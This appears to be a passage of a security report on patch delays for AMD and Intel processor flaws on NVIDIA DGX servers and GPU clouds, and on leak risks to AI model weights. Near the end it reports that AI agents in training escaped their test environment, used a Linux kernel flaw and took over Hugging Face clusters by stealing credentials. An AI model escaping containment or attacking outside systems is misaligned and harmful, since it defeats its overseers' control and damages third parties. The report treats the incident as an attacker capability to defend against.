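NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 24.6.1* reports that the release updated the server to AGESA 1.0.0.H, the version that AMD says contains the Zenbleed fix for Rome. AMD dates that version to 7 November 2023. The date stamp in NVIDIA's file name is 4 June 2024, 210 days later and 316 days after the flaw became public. NVIDIA's notes list 15 AMD flaws that the release addressed, but not Zenbleed, so an owner who searched them for its CVE number would find nothing, although the AGESA version implies that the release includes the fix.

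An earlier release might have included the microcode without mentioning it. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 23.12.1* has a file stamp of 22 November 2023, 15 days after AMD's package. It mentions neither Zenbleed nor a new AGESA version, but refers readers to a separate security bulletin for some of the BIOS changes. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 25.5.4*, from May 2025, doesn't mention Zenbleed either.

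Long delays appear to have been normal for these machines. NVIDIA's *DGX Station A100 System Firmware Changes*, which covers the deskside version, describes a BIOS update that fixed 29 AMD flaws, all with CVE numbers from 2020 or 2021. The update's release number suggests that it came out in January 2024. The DGX A100 release of late 2023 still listed one of the original Spectre flaws, public since January 2018, though operating systems had added their own defences long before.

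The DGX-2 is an older server with Intel processors. The newest BIOS listed in NVIDIA's *DGX-2 System Firmware Changes* is version 0.33, and its entry doesn't mention Downfall. The same notes list a later update to the server's management controller, in package 24.03.1, so NVIDIA was still maintaining the machine after Downfall became public. The BIOS entry refers to a security bulletin for further fixes, so a Downfall fix may be listed there.

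Owners didn't have to wait for any of this firmware, because Linux can load microcode at boot. NVIDIA supplies these servers with DGX OS, which is built on Ubuntu, and Ubuntu had the Rome microcode by 25 July 2023. On 15 August, TuxCare's *Fix CVE(s): CVE-2023-20593* (2023) announced a package for Ubuntu 16.04, released in 2016, so even very old systems could get the microcode within weeks. A DGX A100 owner who updated the operating system and restarted could therefore have been safe from Zenbleed about ten months before the firmware arrived. Owners who ran Red Hat's system waited until September for its packages.

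How long a server stayed exposed therefore depended heavily on whether its owner knew that the fix could come through the operating system. Owners could not have learned this from NVIDIA's firmware notes.

### Who patches a rented GPU server

Oracle and many specialised GPU clouds rent out their A100 machines as bare-metal servers, so customers have to load the microcode and install the kernel changes for Inception themselves.

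AI companies often prefer to rent bare-metal servers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the leading AI labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. The article was published by SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds. A lab with its own security engineers can patch within hours, and it doesn't share its processors with other customers. It still needs the patch if it runs code it doesn't trust, such as programs written by an AI model.

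The next customer doesn't necessarily get the fix. If the previous customer loaded the microcode through the operating system, the server reverts to the version in its BIOS when it loses power. If that version lacks the fix, a new customer who starts from an old system image is exposed. Providers can prevent this by updating the BIOS between rentals or keeping their images current.

### Why a busy AI server is hard to restart

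Restarting an ordinary web server affects only the programs on it, but a large training job usually stops entirely when one of its servers does, because the GPUs on all of them exchange results continually. The operator then restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If the software saves a checkpoint every two hours, an unplanned stop wastes an hour of work on average, or 100 server-hours for a job on 100 servers.

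Updating servers in batches, the usual precaution, can interrupt a training job repeatedly. If the operator restarts those 100 servers in ten batches, the job may stop ten times unless spare servers can take over. Restarting them all together stops it once, but a bad update would then disable the whole cluster. Live migration doesn't solve the problem on Google's cloud, because Google stops and restarts VMs that have GPUs instead of migrating them.

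NVIDIA tells owners of its DGX A100 server to end all GPU activity before updating the firmware, because a heavy workload can interrupt the update and leave a component unusable. It estimates that the whole June 2024 update takes about 97 minutes from the previous release. The BIOS takes only six of those minutes, while one model of power supply takes 59. The server may then need a restart or a full power cycle, after which the owner may have to run the updater again. At 97 minutes each, updating 100 servers one at a time would take almost seven days.

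Research centres face the same choice. According to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026), the university's computing institute found on the morning of 30 April that its cluster was vulnerable to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The vulnerable code was part of the kernel, so staff had to restart the servers. They did so immediately, which killed every running job.

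Late loading would have spared AI customers most of this in 2023, at least for Zenbleed and Downfall. AWS didn't say whether it had restarted any hosts to install the microcode on its G5 machines. For Inception, customers also had to restart their own VMs, and those running long training jobs had good reason to delay the restart.

### What the specialised GPU clouds published

Neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, have grown quickly since 2023. The *Information Security Advisories* page of CoreWeave, one of the largest, has notices from December 2022, November 2023 and July 2024, but none on Zenbleed, Downfall or Inception. A brief web search also found no statement from Lambda, Crusoe or RunPod about the three flaws. Those companies may have written to their customers directly, or may have rented out only bare-metal machines and left customers to apply the fixes.

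CoreWeave's November 2023 notice makes its earlier silence harder to interpret. It concerned the Intel flaw that AWS also fixed in advance that month, and CoreWeave wrote that it had upgraded its systems before the flaw became public. The company evidently had some way of getting Intel's fixes early by then. It could have done the same for Downfall in August without announcing it. Its page has only three notices from about 20 months, so it is clearly not a full record of the flaws the company dealt with.

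More recent tests give some idea of how these companies maintain their machines. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. On one cluster, the software was more than two years out of date and several customers shared machines. The researchers built an attack that ran code in another tenant's environment, using a second account that they also controlled. The provider fixed the problem only after several reminders over a few months. Another provider, whose monitoring system exposed data about banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency, fixed the fault within a week.

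They also found providers that hadn't fixed NVIDIAscape, a flaw publicised in 2025 in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the machine it ran on. At several providers that machine was a VM, which limited the potential damage.

These failures involved containers, networks and drivers, and Nanos and colleagues report no results for processor microcode. The tests therefore can't show which companies fixed Zenbleed in 2023, but they make it risky to assume that a company that published no bulletin had patched anyway. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this industry, though it wrote that every provider had confirmed the fixes or let the testers verify them.

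Some GPU clouds separate customers only by container, without VMs. This is the weakest arrangement against a processor leak because it lacks the hypervisor defences that AWS described.

### What a leak would expose

The most valuable data on many AI servers is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Ormandy gave the speed of his Zenbleed exploit as 30 kb per core per second, which could mean kilobytes or kilobits, and Cloudflare repeated the figure with the same ambiguous unit.

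Leaking a terabyte from one core at 30 kilobytes a second takes about 386 days. Attacking 64 cores at once cuts this to six days. If the rate is in kilobits, both times are eight times longer. The table also includes the fastest rate Moghimi measured for Downfall on a server, 2,570 bytes a second on Cascade Lake.

| Leak | Speed per core | 256-bit key | One terabyte, one core | One terabyte, 64 cores |
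|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed, if "kb" means kilobytes | 30,000 bytes/s | 1 millisecond | 386 days | 6 days |
| Zenbleed, if "kb" means kilobits | 3,750 bytes/s | 9 milliseconds | 8.5 years | 48 days |
| Downfall on Cascade Lake | 2,570 bytes/s | 12 milliseconds | 12 years | 70 days |

Stealing the model would take far longer than six days. The attacker would need to share all 64 cores with the victim and couldn't choose which data leaked. Most of the data would be repeated or unrelated, and nothing would show where each piece belonged in the model.

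Weights in GPU memory also don't pass through the host processor's registers while the GPUs work. They may when the server loads the model, particularly if it has to decrypt the file. Suppose a server loads a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabytes a second, which takes 100 seconds. In that time, 64 cores each leaking 30 kilobytes a second would leak 192 megabytes, about 0.02% of the model. The risk is greater for software that keeps part of a model in ordinary memory and does some of the calculation on the host processor, since those weights pass through its registers repeatedly.

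Keys and credentials are more likely to be stolen. They are small, the host processor handles them often, and one may be enough to fetch everything else. With a stolen storage password and a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an attacker could download a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Linode suggested that customers replace their secrets to guard against this kind of loss. On an AI server, the host processor also handles the text that users send to a model and its replies.

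An incident in July 2026 shows what attackers can do with credentials, although it involved no processor flaw. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents made one of its data-processing programs reveal its credentials and source code. Two days after the attack began, they had administrator control of several of the company's clusters.

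Ordinary software faults have also exposed AI customers more directly than any known use of the 2023 flaws. In September 2025, Google found that an error in its web proxies had sent some replies from models on Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI, to the wrong customers. In February 2026, it announced that it had fixed a Vertex AI flaw that could have let an attacker steal models by creating storage folders under names the software was going to use for another customer.

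### Newer AI servers and Arm processors

AI servers are more varied in 2026 than they were in 2023. Google's A4X machines, for example, combine NVIDIA GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processor, which has Arm-designed cores. The AMD and Intel flaws don't affect Grace, but Arm cores have flaws of their own.

On 14 January 2026 Google published bulletin GCP-2026-004, on a flaw in certain Arm processors that affected A4X and C4A, a general-purpose type of VM. Google rated the flaw medium severity. VulDB's *Arm Neoverse-N2 sensitive information in resource not removed before reuse* lists 11 affected core designs, including Neoverse V2, which Grace uses. The entry's title places the flaw in the same broad class as Zenbleed, in which a processor leaves behind one program's data where another can read it. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, and VulDB knew of no exploit. Google's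 main bulletin page gives no fix date and refers customers to a separate Compute Engine bulletin for details.

Google announced a second, potentially more serious Arm flaw on 9 June and rated its severity high. The flaw lets a program with few privileges write to, but not read, memory that belongs to more privileged software. The summary doesn't list the affected machines, so customers can't tell from it whether A4X is among them.

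Arm designs the cores, but other companies build the chips and supply their firmware. A fix for Grace may therefore have to go through Arm, NVIDIA and the server maker before it reaches a provider, one more company than a fix for an AMD or Intel chip.

The older machines are also still in use. NVIDIA was still issuing firmware for the DGX A100 in May 2025, and the Zen 2 flaw that AMD disclosed in May 2026 affects the Rome processors in those servers and in AWS's G5 machines. AMD isn't offering microcode for Rome this time, so DGX owners have to get the fix from the maker of their operating system.

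### When AI models write the exploits

Fix times matter more if attackers need less time to turn a published fix into an attack. This is now a serious concern for software, because anyone can compare the old and new source code and ask an AI model to explain what the change repairs. Comparing microcode files reveals much less because they are opaque. AI couldn't have made Zenbleed more urgent, because Ormandy released a working exploit on the day he announced the flaw.

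The table compares exploit and fix times and lists the processor leak separately from the software flaws. Fragnesia is another Linux kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine.

| Flaw | Type | Working exploit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenbleed, 2023 | Processor leak | Public on the day of disclosure | AWS G5 and G4ad: at most 4.3 days; DGX A100 firmware: about 316 days |
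| Januscape, 2026 | Hypervisor software | Public on the day of disclosure | Google: under way that day, no completion date |
| CVE-2026-64561 | Hypervisor software | Public within about two days | Google: within about three days |
| Copy Fail, 2026 | Linux kernel | Public by 30 April | Penn State: restarted its cluster that day |
| Fragnesia, 2026 | Linux kernel | Possibly used by AI agents by early July | Google's Ubuntu container machines: 63 days after its first bulletin |

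The Fragnesia entry depends on a guess. OpenAI reported that its agents used a recent, public Linux kernel flaw during their escape but didn't name it, and Nanos and colleagues think it was probably Fragnesia. Google published a bulletin about Fragnesia on 14 May, but didn't list fixed versions for customers who run containers on Ubuntu machines until 16 July, about a week after the agents used the unnamed flaw. If the guess is right, AI agents were exploiting Fragnesia while some cloud customers were still waiting for a fix.

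Nanos and colleagues also used AI models to attack flaws that were already public. They built an attack from one tenant on another in an afternoon, but the target was badly out of date, so this doesn't measure how long a model takes to turn a new fix into an exploit. They also wrote much of the code themselves. Anthropic's Fable refused to help, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked the results for a while before it began refusing too. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were more useful but less reliable, and DeepSeek V4 sometimes produced exploits that didn't work. Skilled attackers can save time this way, though the article gives no figure for how much.

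The number of published flaws is weaker evidence. Nanos and colleagues expected a surge in reports about widely used AI software but found no clear change in most of their data. Organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected companies a model to find flaws in their software, did report significantly more flaws. But the researchers had run many tests and acknowledged that a few would look significant by chance. The counts also measure how many flaws people find and report, so they don't include exploits that attackers build from published fixes.

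AI may affect processor security more by weakening embargoes than by speeding up exploits. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has argued that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", because other people with the same models will find them too. Nanos and colleagues still advise GPU clouds to join NVIDIA's embargo programme, so that they can prepare patches before a flaw becomes public. Their examples are all software flaws, and a processor leak is harder to find by reading code. But Moghimi needed only a small change to an existing tool to make it detect Downfall, and Intel kept that flaw secret for 349 days. If AI makes such searches easier, a provider can't assume its servers are safe during an embargo.
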